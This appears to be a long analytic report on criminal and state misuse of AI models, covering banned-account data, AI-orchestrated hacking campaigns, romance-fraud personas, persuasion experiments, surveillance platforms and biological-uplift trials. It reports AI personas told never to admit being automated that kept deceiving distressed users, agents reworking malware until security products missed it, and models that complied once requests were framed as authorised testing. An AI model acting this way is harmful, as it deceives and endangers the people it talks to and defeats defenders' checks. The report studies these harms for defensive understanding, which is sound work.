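### What 832 banned accounts did

Simulations can show what a model is able to do when researchers direct it to attack. To find out what criminals and spies ask models for, Guru and colleagues matched the activity of the 832 banned accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. The 13,873 actions they recorded covered all 14 of the catalogue's tactics.

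Most accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. About two-thirds (560) used it to work on malicious software, and nearly as many used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement (moving between systems inside a network), which made up 0.7% of recorded actions. So although the median account covered 16 techniques, most accounts used AI for programming, while a person or ordinary software did the work inside the victim's network.

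Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026) at the security company Vectra AI observe in *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection* that attackers mostly use AI on their own machines, where defenders cannot see it. A company that waits for visibly "AI-driven" behaviour on its network would therefore miss most of the help its attackers get from AI.

Over the year, activity shifted somewhat towards live operations. Between the first and second halves, developing tools became 12% less common and phishing 8.6% less common. Looking up accounts on a victim's systems, which implies the attacker has already got in, became 8.9% more common. The median number of techniques stayed the same, so a wider range of techniques cannot explain why the share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%.

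Anthropic's risk score adds three parts: how threatening the actor is, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. A calculation of the chance of success would multiply instead. Under multiplication, someone who builds working malicious software but has no known victim would score zero, because one factor is zero, and Anthropic wants to notice that person early. Adding is sensible for deciding which accounts to investigate.

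Breadth correlated only weakly with risk (0.27), which implies that it accounts for about 7% of the variation in risk (0.27 squared). Technical skill had a similar correlation, 0.28, after the researchers removed skill from the risk score to avoid comparing it with itself. Lateral movement was the strongest marker of high risk. The 54 accounts that used AI for it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

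### Orchestration as the mark of danger

Guru and colleagues conclude from these figures, and from one case in particular, that the most dangerous actors differ from others in their orchestration, meaning how well they get a model to link the stages of an attack and choose the next step itself. The case is GTG-1002, the top-scoring group, a suspected state-sponsored operation that Anthropic made public in November 2025. Even several low-risk accounts used more techniques than GTG-1002 did.

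The conclusion is plausible, and the simulations support it, but the study cannot prove it. MITRE's catalogue has no entry for orchestration, so the researchers could not count it across the 832 accounts. They found that breadth and skill explain little, and then looked at what was unusual about the top case, GTG-1002. But that case was also unusual because it broke into government bodies and critical infrastructure in several countries, which would raise the "harm" part of its score even if a human team had carried out every step.

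The finding about lateral movement may be partly circular. Guru and colleagues say that lateral movement carries one of the highest weights in their scoring, so accounts that used it would tend to score higher anyway.

The data have other limits. They come from one company, which chose accounts it had enough information to classify. They omit attackers who avoided detection and anything that banned users did by hand or with another company's model. For example, a user who wrote code with Claude and then moved through a network with DeepSeek would appear only to have prepared for an attack. The scores draw partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, and outsiders cannot recalculate the scores from the published figures. Better detection may also explain part of the rise in risk ratings.

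Even so, a count of techniques is a bad measure of danger, and the claim about orchestration has support beyond one company's scores. OpenAI uses a similar idea in its rules for releasing models. One of the two ways a model can reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

### Four campaigns

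GTG-1002 connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source security tools. Claude ran the tools, interpreted the results and decided what to try next, from reconnaissance to data theft. In its November 2025 report, Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. People picked about thirty targets, built the scaffolding and approved a few important decisions in each attack, such as whether to move from exploring a system to breaking into it. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

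Most of the evidence for this account comes from Anthropic. MITRE's public catalogue lists the campaign as *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, but the entry cites Anthropic's report as its evidence, so it is not independent confirmation. When the report came out, some security researchers criticised it for giving no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same intruder. Others doubted that criminals and spies could get so much more out of the model than legitimate testers did. The results from AISI's simulations have since weakened the second objection, though they can't confirm what happened in this campaign.

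In February 2026, the Israeli security firm Gambit Security reported that it had discovered a breach of Mexican government agencies. It said one unidentified person had used Claude for about a month, starting in December 2025, to find weaknesses in government networks, write programs to exploit them and automate the theft of data. According to the firm, the hacker stole 150 gigabytes, including tax and voter records. The hacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude's answers fell short, so a person was still connecting some of the steps of the attack. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts, which supports the claim that the hacker used Claude. The extent of the breach is less certain, because some of the agencies Gambit named denied that anyone had broken in.

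The Russian-linked group GTG-20006 used AI at every stage of a spying campaign, according to Anthropic. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, with a particular interest in military drones. AI agents set up websites and messages to deceive victims, ran commands on compromised systems, and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Other agents watched for signs that security products had begun to recognise the group's malicious software, then altered and rebuilt the software until those products no longer recognised it.

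That last loop could reduce the work that detection creates for attackers. Each time defenders learned to recognise a tool, someone used to have to write a new one. Anthropic says that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", respond faster than defenders can update their detection. The agents were working against known products in the group's own tests, which is easier than evading a security team that is looking for unusual behaviour.

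People chose GTG-20006's targets and directed its movement through networks, and they stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions. Anthropic links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence. In July 2026, Microsoft published a report on one of the group's methods, which involved taking over hotel Wi-Fi. The report helps confirm that the attacks took place, but the evidence of how much of the work AI did comes from Anthropic.

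Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays, were less careful and often faster. In one attack, they broke into a software provider and used its connections to reach the data of about 200 of its customers. They then took login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another attack, they used one stolen developer credential to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

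The affiliates gave the agents general goals, such as finding out what a stolen credential could open, and often did not understand the victim's systems themselves. The affiliates still had to decide whom to extort and make the demands. They also made elementary mistakes. One left the address of his own server exposed and uploaded material to a public website from inside a victim's network.

The affiliates also stole the keys that companies use to pay for AI services. One affiliate used a victim's key to run further attacks for about three weeks. The victim paid for the computing, and the activity appeared to come from the victim's account. This lowers the cost of an attack to almost nothing and makes it harder for an AI company to know whom to ban.

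Anthropic also vouches for the ShinyHunters account but does not name most of the victims. Some of the more alarming details, such as the ability to control car chargers in people's homes, come only from the criminals' claims. The company says it picked the most notable cases, so they cannot show how common such attacks are. On the other hand, the attackers in all these cases used Claude models less capable than Anthropic's best.

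### Evidence from the FBI

In November 2026 the FBI warned that criminals and states were using ARTEX, a free program that connects a language model of the user's choice to a set of hacking agents. The warning provided evidence of joined-up attacks from a source other than AI companies observing their own customers. A Chinese security engineer had released ARTEX that summer for authorised network testing. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, quotes the FBI's finding that the tool "significantly reduces the time required to chain attack techniques". In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining an administrator's powers in under three hours.

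Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that attackers using ARTEX stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, and attacked customers of a backup service, which opened the way to more than 2,250 other organisations. Most of the attackers' copies of ARTEX that investigators examined used Chinese models, in particular cheap ones from DeepSeek, which did not refuse when users described the work as authorised testing.

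Other companies observed the same tool. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon's decoy systems recorded ARTEX agents at work for a month, and that the security firm CrowdStrike had seen a Chinese group use them to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. Together with the FBI's alert, these reports are evidence that AI companies are not the only ones to have seen automated intrusion.

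Several large American computer systems failed in the days around the alert, including the one that keeps air traffic moving, but *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence linking the outages to the tool. The FBI says that ARTEX produces a lot of conspicuous traffic that may trigger alerts. Irregular and *AgentCyberRange* found the same weakness in tests. Speed partly makes up for it, because an attack that finishes in three hours may be over before anyone has read those alerts.

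ARTEX also makes orchestration a less reliable way to identify the most dangerous people. GTG-1002 needed skill to build its own scaffolding, but anyone who downloads ARTEX gets scaffolding that somebody else built. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once. The developer took the original down in October, but copies and a paid version were still circulating a month later. Good orchestration still makes an attack more dangerous, but it is now much weaker evidence of the skill of the person who started it.

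## How cheap copies scale fraud, persuasion and surveillance

Fraud, propaganda and surveillance mostly take time, whereas breaking into a well-defended network takes rare skills, some of which attackers can now download. Almost any fluent adult can flirt with a lonely stranger, rewrite a news story with a political slant or summarise what someone has posted online, but doing so thousands of times is expensive. These harms therefore show what cheap copies of an AI system add when the skills are common.

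### What researchers expected in 2018

Brundage, Avin and colleagues predicted in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that, unless defences improved, AI would let more people carry out familiar attacks, let each attacker do so more often, and make it worthwhile to attack people who had not previously justified the effort. The prediction rests on three properties of AI systems. A system is efficient if, after training, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable if more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. AI also spreads easily, because attackers can generally get software and research findings with much less trouble than hardware.

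One of Brundage and colleagues' main examples was spear phishing, in which a fraudster studies a victim and writes a tailored message, often posing as a friend or colleague. This works better than sending everyone the same message, but it takes skilled labour, so attackers had to choose between many crude attempts and a few good ones. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to weaken that trade-off. They also thought that attackers might no longer need to speak the victim's language, that chatbots might win people's trust over long conversations, and that authoritarian states would make fuller use of data they already collected but could not afford to analyse.

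All of these expectations have come true in at least one case that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. The 2018 forecast covered technology that seemed plausible within five years, and these cases date from 2025 and 2026, so if they are typical, the forecast expected this misuse somewhat too soon. One of the forecast's 26 authors, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic, so the forecast and this evidence for it are not fully independent.

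The prediction that attacks would become harder to trace has been less accurate. Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers and disguised their location to reach Claude, but then repeatedly named their institutions and roles in their conversations with it. A company that rents out a model can see what its customers are doing with it as they work, unlike when someone runs an open-weight model privately.

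### The price of one approach

Suppose a fraudster spends *c* on each approach, and a share *r* of the people approached pay up. Each of them loses *v*, and collecting the money costs the fraudster *m* per victim, for example in fees to people who launder it. The average profit from one approach is

$$r(v - m) - c$$

so the smallest loss that makes an approach worthwhile is

$$v^{*} = m + \frac{c}{r}$$

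Brundage and colleagues mention an early demonstration by researchers at the security company ZeroFox, whose system wrote tweets to suit each target's interests and got many targets to click on a link. Clicks don't show how many people would have paid, so all the figures in the next table are invented.

| Kind of approach | Cost of one approach | Share who pay | Cost of collecting | Smallest worthwhile loss |
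|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same message to everyone | $0.001 | 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $200 |
| Tailored by a person | $20 | 1 in 100 | $100 | $2,100 |
| Tailored by AI | $0.20 | 1 in 100 | $100 | $120 |

In this example, bulk messages are profitable if the typical victim loses more than $200, but nearly everyone ignores them. A human fraudster who tailors each message can fool more careful people, but loses money unless a victim has at least $2,100 to take. AI lowers that threshold to $120. This puts people at risk who are too careful to fall for a bulk message and were not rich enough to interest a human fraudster. Anthropic describes the same shift in hacking, where cheaper labour makes marginal targets worth attacking.

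The approach became a hundred times cheaper, but the threshold fell only about 17-fold because collecting the money costs as much as before. If collection cost $1,000 per victim, AI would lower the threshold only from $3,000 to $1,020. Even if greater public suspicion made people ten times less likely to fall for AI-written approaches, the threshold in the last row would rise only to $300.

### A dating service with 4,700 invented people

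In one large fraud, a Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, according to Anthropic, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages, or nearly 170,000 a day. If each message took a person one minute to write, the studio would have needed about 350 people working eight-hour shifts every day.

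Users got a limited number of messages and matches and bought more with in-app coins, so the studio earned money by keeping conversations going. The personas took each conversation through a fixed sequence of stages, were instructed never to admit they were automated, and deflected requests for photos or video calls. Separate software tracked which users were becoming suspicious.

The studio still needed people for live video calls, although Brundage and colleagues thought that chatbots might eventually pass as human in them. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real gig workers, who made these calls and followed users on social media to convince them that the service was genuine. If that ratio held throughout, there were more than 1,500 of these workers. A weaker model helped them by suggesting three replies to each message, and the worker tapped one.

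Some users told the personas about serious illness or acute distress. In a small number of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, the model's reasoning mentioned the harm, but its replies stayed in character. A hired writer might have taken pity on the user, or at least told a friend about the job. No single exchange revealed the fraud, because the instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app. Anthropic doesn't say how much money users lost, so the case is better evidence of how much labour AI can replace than of how much damage the fraud did.

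### Persuasion under test

The savings would matter less if AI were much worse than skilled humans at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing the two, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI or a person who argued for it. Nobody told participants whether their partner was an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

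The human persuaders ranged from randomly chosen online workers to 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned after spending eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

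| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none exceeded the AI average.

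The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the coached debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over them disappeared. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were largely unable to tell true claims from false ones. This is a correlation, and the limit changed length, speed and content together, so the experiment can't show that the claims themselves persuaded people. But it gives little reason to expect that inaccuracy would make a dishonest campaign less persuasive, at least within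 one conversation.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for Save the Children, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, Claude increased the average gift by 21p and the canvassers by 7p.

Raising money for a real charity is legitimate, but its costs work in the same way as those of fraud. At late-2026 token prices, a ten-minute AI conversation would cost roughly 10p, assuming replies as long as those in the political experiments. Ten minutes of a canvasser's time cost Hackenburg and colleagues about £23, and would have cost £2 even at £12 an hour. The firm's real campaigns for the charity had raised about £36.50 per donor, enough to pay for human labour. An extra 21p would cover the cost of the AI conversation but not the canvasser's time.

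Even the AI conversations would have lost money if their cost had included paying the participants for their attention. The researchers paid them about £12 an hour, so ten minutes of listening cost £2, about twenty times as much as the AI's side of the conversation.

The effects also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants from the political experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A scam may need a victim's agreement for only a few minutes, so the fading is less reassuring about fraud than about attempts to change a country's politics.

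### Attention, distribution, payment and trust

A message does nothing unless someone sees it, believes it and acts on it, and a fraudster must also find a way to take the money. These steps, rather than the labour of writing, may always have been the main limit. If so, much more content may do little extra harm.

The objection is strong when the aim is to sway a whole electorate. If one voter in a hundred had a full conversation with an AI as persuasive as the one in the experiments, the average attitude across the electorate would move by about 0.13 points out of 100 at first, and by 0.02 points some months later. Hackenburg and colleagues note that long conversations are hard to arrange outside a paid survey, and that how many people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is.

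Real propaganda campaigns fit this pattern. Anthropic described nine influence operations and rated most of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content confined to one community on one platform, to 6. The scale mainly measures how far content spreads, not how many people it persuades. The next table lists five of the nine.

| Operation | What it produced with Claude | Category |
|---|---|---|
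| Political campaign in Kenya | Posts in batches of 50, written to look spontaneous | 1 |
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, for some 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| Turkish company targeting Malaysia | A fake news site, false dossiers and software to run about 1,000 fake accounts | 2 |
| One person in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, for videos | 3 |
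| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily material for a radio station | 4 |

The French agency published almost 9,000 articles, most of which attracted little visible interest. The Russian operation reached further because it had a radio station with existing listeners. Across the nine cases, the widest genuine reach came through state media. AI removed most of the work of writing, but the operators who gained an audience mostly had a way to reach one already.

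However, the low ratings may partly reflect early detection, because Anthropic sees operations while people are still preparing them and closed several before they could build an audience. Anthropic also cannot follow content once it leaves Claude, so it relies on public sources and other companies to learn what happened next. Some cases do not rely on Anthropic alone. A tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on its own service led to the Kenyan case, and an outside group that investigates Russian influence helped identify the people behind the radio operation.

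Some operations do not need a large audience. A network that Anthropic links to an exiled Iranian opposition group copied a real activist's Telegram account. Its operators had Claude study about 8,400 of his posts and then hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know it wasn't him. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were talking to strangers, and people may well trust a friend more. The network could exploit trust that the activist had spent years building.

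Another operator, whom Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates, wrote speeches about the war in Sudan for two supposedly independent witnesses at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic is inconsistent about whether anyone delivered them. The speeches would have needed to reach only a few diplomats to be useful. Anthropic put the operation in category 3 and says a higher rating would have required evidence of broad public attention or an effect on policy, neither of which it could confirm.

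Fraud depends even less on attention, because it can make money from a tiny share of the people it reaches. Collecting payment and winning trust are more serious obstacles. The dating studio needed app stores to carry its apps, so it hid some features during the stores' reviews, including one that sent users to outside payment companies. It also needed human faces on video calls. The business kept running, but it still had costs and places where it could be caught, which cheaper text could not remove.

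### How a small office can watch many people

Surveillance faces few of these limits, because a watcher needs only data about people, not their attention, trust or money. Brundage and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that many authoritarian governments could already collect data on most of their citizens, but that using it efficiently cost too much because somebody had to read it.

One model can now do several of the jobs involved in surveillance. It can translate posts from many languages and turn each one into a record with the same fields, such as the writer's location, social group and political leaning. It can also match records that seem to concern the same person on different platforms, and rank the results so that an official reads only the top few. A company that Anthropic says is probably an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor gave Claude posts in batches of about 25 and got back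 such records, with a confidence rating for each judgement. Anthropic banned the account while the project was still a pilot.

A surveillance office with few translators and analysts used to need a list of suspects before it could start. Software that reads everything lets the office search a whole population for suspects. An Iranian unit analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts. At ten seconds per tweet, a person would have needed about 430 hours, or nearly eleven working weeks, just to read them.

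Translation also lets an office act on the information it collects. A Chinese operator who spoke no Arabic collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups to find people in Syria who might inform on Uyghur fighters. Claude helped identify people who were under financial stress or separated from their families, wrote messages to approach them in the local dialect, and translated their replies as they arrived. It also checked the messages for mistakes in the role of an Arabic-speaking expert. It refused some requests, including one for help with covert interrogation. Anthropic suspects, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

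In another Chinese case, a unit that monitored religious groups once employed many teams of analysts. According to Anthropic, a single office with an AI assistant now does that work and produces thousands of investigations a month. Its targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhist organisations and private citizens. The reports had a standard section for scandals and other facts officials could use as leverage. Anthropic could see the documents but not how officials used them, and thousands of thin reports might be less useful than a few dozen careful ones.

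Surveillance on a larger scale also produces more mistakes. In a fictional scenario by Brundage and colleagues, police detain a man because a prediction system with 99.9% accuracy has flagged him. A system that monitored 25 million phone users and wrongly flagged one in a thousand would accuse 25,000 innocent people. A court that required evidence would reject most of those accusations, but a security service that wants to frighten people may not mind the errors.

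Anthropic describes a surveillance platform in Mali that covers roughly 25 million SIM cards. A single consultant, probably working for the state intelligence service, used Claude to design and write most of the software. The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls from all three national mobile operators, recognises the same voice on different SIM cards, and checks people against the national biometric register. An official can enter any phone number and receive a written dossier. The consultant had the warrant requirement removed from that part of the system.

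AI did the work of a team of engineers here, but it could not have supplied the calls or the register, which only a state could readily obtain. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the platform runs on local machines with local models, so the ban did not shut it down.

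## Biological weapons and the limits of knowledge

A fraudster, a hacker or a surveillance office can do nearly all of their work on computers, but a biological weapon requires somebody to handle living material in a laboratory and then release it. A chatbot can advise that person but cannot do the physical work. Biological weapons still appear in many worst-case accounts of AI misuse, because a disease that spreads from person to person could go on killing long after the attacker had stopped.

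The skills involved fall into four broad kinds: planning, acquiring materials and equipment, laboratory work, and delivery. Planning is mostly reading and reasoning, which language models do well. The other three depend on suppliers, machines and cells that may die for no obvious reason. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway, with technical, operational and motivational barriers along the way. A complete test of that pathway would come close to building a weapon. Guerra adds that the risk of the whole pathway is very hard to test, so researchers rely on snapshots of parts of it.

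AI models can help people a great deal on written tests, but in the largest laboratory trial they helped little, if at all. How much to worry about AI and biological weapons depends largely on why those results differ.

### Measuring what AI adds

Marginal risk is the harm to expect from an AI system beyond what people could already do with existing tools. In the terms of the simple calculation of expected harm, it is

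$$\Delta R = N \times H \times (P_{\text{AI}} - P_{0})$$

where *N* is the number of attempts, *H* is the harm from a successful one, and the two probabilities are the chances of success with AI and with existing tools alone. The formula holds *N* fixed, which may be wrong. Guerra raises the possibility that a model could motivate someone to cause harm in the first place.

Some studies report uplift as a ratio and others as a difference in percentage points. A rise from 20% to 40% and a rise from one in a million to two in a million both double the chance of success, but the first would add far more successful attacks. Nobody can measure the chance that a real attack would succeed, so researchers measure a ratio on harmless tasks and hope that it is similar for dangerous ones. The ratio is least likely to hold if the real project contains a step much harder than anything in the test.

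Early sceptics thought that AI models would offer little beyond a search engine. Jasper Götting of SecureBio disagrees in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, saying that getting an answer with all the information already assembled is very different from trying, and probably failing, to find the pieces. A study can test which view is right by comparing people who use AI with a group that has the internet but no AI.

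Open-weight models complicate the comparison because they are now among the existing tools. Guerra's team at RAND found that several were quite comparable to the leading models and that their safeguards were inexpensive to remove. A new closed model with good safeguards adds little to what an attacker could already do with such a model. But small additions can accumulate. If each of five releases raises an attacker's chance of success by 20% over the release before, the five together multiply it by about 2.5, yet comparing each release only with the previous one would never reveal a large change. A control group with no AI is increasingly artificial, but comparing against it shows the total increase.

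The choice of participants also matters, because results for novices may not hold for experts. In some studies, participants write a plan that experts grade, and in others they make something in a laboratory. Researchers also have to decide whether to turn the model's safeguards off, to measure what the model can do, or leave them on, to measure what an ordinary customer would get.

### Plans on paper

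The first large studies used written plans. In an exercise that RAND published in 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked 36 people, from novices to experts, to write plans for a biological attack. Some used the internet and one of two language models, while others used only the internet. Compared with plans made using only the internet, those made with one model scored slightly higher and those made with the other slightly lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used public versions of the models, which refused some of their requests.

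In the same year, OpenAI tested a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests, in a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. With the model, the experts' answers were 0.88 points more accurate on a ten-point scale, and the students' were 0.25 points more accurate. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the experts' measured gain was larger, contrary to the common assumption that AI mainly helps beginners.

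These results are out of date because the models were much weaker than today's. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that novices with Claude wrote somewhat better plans than novices without it, though even the best plan had mistakes that would have made it fail. Later that year, biologists with doctorates who used Claude Opus 4.5 did 1.97 times as well on a written virology task as those with only the internet. In Anthropic's 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, experts with the model scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those without it, but no plan was fully viable.

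The trials used different tasks and scoring, and Anthropic was testing its own product, so their results are a rough guide to the trend. The gains seem to have grown a lot, but the best plans have still failed.

### Tests of troubleshooting

Experiments often fail, and much of a biologist's expertise consists of working out why. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about such problems. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took. Models on their own scored 55–61%, about as well as teams of the best human virologists. Novices who used models scored 28% in a study by Scale AI's research division.

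Novices with AI did slightly better than leading experts, but only about half as well as the models did alone. Part of the gap may come from differences between the models. The rest presumably arose because novices had to decide what to ask and which answers to believe. Across several biology tests in the Scale AI study, novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices without them, but less accurate than the models alone.

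Laboratory work is harder for a novice than these tests. The test question already contains an expert's description of what went wrong, including the details that matter. A novice who sees only that the cells look odd must first notice those details and put them into words. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping.

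### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site tested this in a trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

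Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff told them what to produce but not how, so they had to find a procedure, learn to use the equipment and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from. The exercise used a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself and is relatively simple to make.

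The main measure in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* was whether novices completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The paper also gives the success rate for each task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
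| Joining pieces of DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

In the last row, 4 of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, compared with 5 of 76 in the other group. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, it would have had the higher success rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect.

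The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. But they chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than one they had planned in advance. The interval is most useful for its upper end, which makes a very large effect unlikely for the models of mid-2025.

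AI did help people get further. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI grew the cells, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference.

### Wrong forecasts and uneven novices

Before the trial, subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The trial's designers assumed 18.8% and 40.4% when deciding how many people to recruit. In both sets of figures, AI slightly more than doubles the success rate, but all four figures were too high.

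One of the trial's leaders, writing for METR (2026), reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. He also values it as a baseline, since experts had disagreed strongly about what unaided novices could do. The forecasts concern a training exercise in a safe laboratory. They are not estimates of how likely an attack is, and nobody can check such estimates against 153 trials.

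The trial also shows that help adds little to a project when it comes at a step people can often do without it. AI was most clearly useful for growing cells, the core task that most people without AI could already do. Raising that success rate from 55% to 69% multiplies the chance of finishing all three tasks by at most about 1.25, and even perfect help would multiply it by only 1.8. Perfect help with joining DNA could multiply it by more than five, because the internet group succeeded at that task only 18% of the time, but the models gave no measurable help with it.

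Participants also differed greatly. They had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus, so if success at the other two tasks had been independent, about 2% of the internet group (12% × 18%) and 3% of the AI group (18% × 16%) would have completed all three. The actual shares were 6.6% and 5.2%, which suggests that people who succeeded at one hard task tended to succeed at the other. The average novice's performance is therefore a poor guide to the danger from the most able novices.

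A real project would be harder than the trial in several ways. The participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and they did each task separately, so a flawed product from one never spoiled the next. The trial also did not cover delivery. But a determined group could work for years, divide the labour and ask people for help, while the participants had eight weeks and could not study at home. METR leaves open whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

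### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Models that beat experts on written tests did little for novices in the lab, possibly because the hard part of the work was physical. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean.

Another possibility is that the participants did not know how to use the models. Those in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never uploaded a photograph, which would often have been the easiest way to show what had gone wrong. However, neither heavier use nor uploading more images predicted success at growing cells. The AI group's belief that the models were helping fell between the second and eighth weeks, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

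Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models also often gave plausible but incorrect advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), published in November 2026 by researchers at SecureBio and RAND, looks more closely at the task of joining DNA. It concentrates on the design stage, in which participants chose pieces of DNA and a way to join them. That stage needs only a computer, so the models should have been good at it.

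Of the 60 people in the AI group who ordered materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having ordered the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, so a lack of practical skill seemed to be the main problem. But many had ordered several sets of pieces, only some of which were right. The participants' notebooks show that 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another four used the right pieces with an unsuitable method. That left 29 people with a design that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the earlier count.

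If all 60 had started with a workable design and done as well as those 29, about 25 would have succeeded, which is a third of the whole AI group instead of 16%. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose a workable design may also have been more careful in the lab. Even so, bad design accounted for a good part of what looked like a lack of practical skill. The internet group did about as well without AI, so the models' mistakes explain why AI failed to help, but not why the task was hard.

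This makes the trial a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues find that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle badly worded questions much better. Novices' practical skills should improve more slowly than the models, which are updated every few months. Better advice on the problems seen in the trial does not prove that novices would now succeed, and only another laboratory trial could measure how much it helps.

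Such trials struggle to keep up with new models. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and companies released four new leading models while it was running. The trial leader who wrote for METR thinks skilled staff are a bigger constraint than money, and proposes running a new trial about every six months to check what written tests seem to show.

### Is practical skill still a barrier?

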